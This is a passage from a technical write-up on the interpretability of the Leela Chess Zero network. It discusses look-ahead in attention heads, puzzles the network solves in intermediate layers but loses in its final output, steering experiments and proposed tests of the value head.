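| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and about 60% of the total gain comes after layer 11. The late rise fits the patching results, since L12H12 passes information about the third move to the first move's square at about this point. But an earlier layer with a low rating can still contain tactical information. After layer 10 the policy plays at only 1082, although patching shows that information about the third move is already present and important. The policy head may be unable to use it until later layers have moved it to the right square.

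### Solutions lost in the output

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if Leela finds the solution in an intermediate layer and then rejects it. Their 8,648 forgotten puzzles passed nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues' puzzles. The full network must also give more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones have been played. Under the same filters, the network solves 23,601 puzzles. Forgotten puzzles are less common in an unfiltered set, where their figures imply about 450 in 10,000.

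Some intermediate layers might favour the winning move by luck or for a shallow reason. For example, early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles start with one. Sandmann and colleagues give two reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation. First, in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move is still on top after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, removes it. Second, when they repeated the look-ahead tests, patching the third move's target square had a clear effect in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test.

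A test of whether the solutions depended on look-ahead used 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed this effect and in which the winning move ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the look-ahead weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when the head's largest other weight was zeroed. Also zeroing a similar weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the corresponding control. These are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Still, the direct evidence that look-ahead produced the lost solution covers only a minority of the 8,648 puzzles.

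Sandmann and colleagues attribute the losses to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they calculated which change in activations would make the final policy put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed layer 13's activations in the opposite direction, a technique called steering. Steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength. On the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Steering in random directions helped much less.

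The steering result is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But steering does more than uncover solutions the network had already found, because no layer had previously solved roughly 240 of the 519 puzzles gained (calculated from the paper's percentages). Puzzles reward forcing moves, so making the network less cautious could help even where it had calculated nothing. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety terms were only proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices. The proxy effect explained some of the benefit, but three of the four terms helped more than it predicted.

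They also ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, with the settings used to generate the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the policy to play that move, so the final output is a mistake when judged against the network's training target.

### The value before and after the winning move

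All these interventions measure the policy, while the regression predicts the value. The value head favours the winning move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, but that result comes from evaluating positions one ply later, where the tactic is shorter. In an appendix, Sandmann and colleagues report the value head's average predictions for the puzzle position itself, called the root. The column for v below is calculated from their figures.

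| | Win | Draw | Loss | v = P(win) − P(loss) | Win after the winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | −0.15 | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 0.48 | 88.6% |

At the root of the forgotten puzzles, the value head on average gives a loss a higher probability than a win, and the policy head ranks another move above the solution, so the two heads' outputs are consistent.

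A deep Stockfish search should score most of these positions close to 1, because each has a winning move. The network's average value is −0.15, so a regression would produce very large residuals. The patching and ablation results show that the network had still calculated the tactic in many of these positions, so a large residual doesn't prove that look-ahead is absent. Even in the solved puzzles, where the policy finds the move and the signs of look-ahead are strongest, the average value is only about halfway to a certain win.

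The low root value could be a correct forecast if players in the training games would also miss the move. Sandmann and colleagues give some support to this idea by averaging the values one ply later, weighted by the policy:

V̂(s) = Σ π(m | s) V(s → m),

where π(m | s) is the probability the policy gives to move m in position s, and V(s → m) is the value after that move, from the viewpoint of the player who made it. On the forgotten puzzles, this average gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% that the value head predicts directly. The root value is thus roughly right for a player who picks moves from the raw policy, which gives the winning move a probability of only 16.9%.

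But Leela's training games use search, which strongly favours the winning move. If a player using search chose that move 93.1% of the time and then won 75.6% of those games, its chance of winning would be at least 70%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages and the positions probably never occurred in training. It still suggests that the root value is wrong, and not just a forecast of imperfect play. The root value may closely match the raw policy because the two heads share layers and so miss the same tactics.

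Jenner and colleagues note that the mechanisms they found are in the part of the network that the two heads share. The value head could therefore use them, but it may not. The policy's score for a move depends on two squares, so information about the third move has to reach one of them. By contrast, the value head compresses each square's activations to 32 numbers and combines all 64 squares. It could take information about the rook's mate directly from h4, without L12H12. Zeroing the L12H12 weight might then leave the value unchanged even if the value depended on look-ahead.

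### Running the same tests on the root value

Sandmann and colleagues read out the root value but did not intervene on it. The experiments proposed below would keep the current board as the input and measure v at the root, without playing the winning move first.

The positions should come from the Stockfish comparison, because selecting puzzles that the policy solves would favour tactics suited to the policy head. Suitable positions have a quiescence score close to the static score but a deep score at least two pawns away from both, which indicates a tactic beyond simple captures. The network's value should be close to the deep score in some of these positions and close to the static score in others.

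Each position also needs an altered board on which the tactic fails. The paired positions proposed as a control would work, but patching is informative only if v differs between the two boards. The altered boards of Sandmann and colleagues already meet this condition, because each alteration had to lower v by more than 0.1. Someone could reuse those boards after removing the ones where Stockfish's static score also changes, since an extra enemy pawn lowers the value without any tactics.

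For each square and layer, the result could be the fraction of the difference that the patch transfers:

F = (v_original − v_patched) / (v_original − v_altered).

If the original board has a value of 0.70, the altered board 0.10 and the patched run 0.40 (invented numbers), then F = 0.5. A high F for the third move's target square in the middle layers would suggest that the value uses look-ahead, if the other squares had much smaller effects. Patches in the last layer would be harder to interpret, because the value head uses every square there and a patch may only change what it receives about the piece on that square. Monroe and colleagues describe a network design with a different value head, which averages the final activations over all the squares, so results from T82 might not carry over to that design.

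An ablation would zero weights in L12H12 and the piece heads, using the first and third moves of Stockfish's best line to choose which weights. The piece heads may be more informative than L12H12, since the value head doesn't need information to reach the first move's square. A suitable control is to zero the largest other weight in the same head, as Sandmann and colleagues did.

If the value head also loses solutions, reading it out layer by layer would show the chance of winning rise in the middle layers and fall in the last one. Sandmann and colleagues' search experiments don't test this, because they read the policy from layer 13 but left the value head on the full network. Intermediate values may be badly scaled, and the test would need quiet positions with similar final values for comparison. Steering needs the same comparison, because a push towards bolder play might raise v in all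 positions, including those with no tactic.

One could also rerun the regression with the look-ahead weights set to zero, recalculating v for the whole sample and measuring how much of the static gap a deep search score still explains. Any loss of accuracy will tend to reduce this share, so the control should zero other weights that do equal damage to v in quiet positions. If the share fell further without the look-ahead weights than in the control, look-ahead would account for some of the agreement between the network's value and Stockfish's search.
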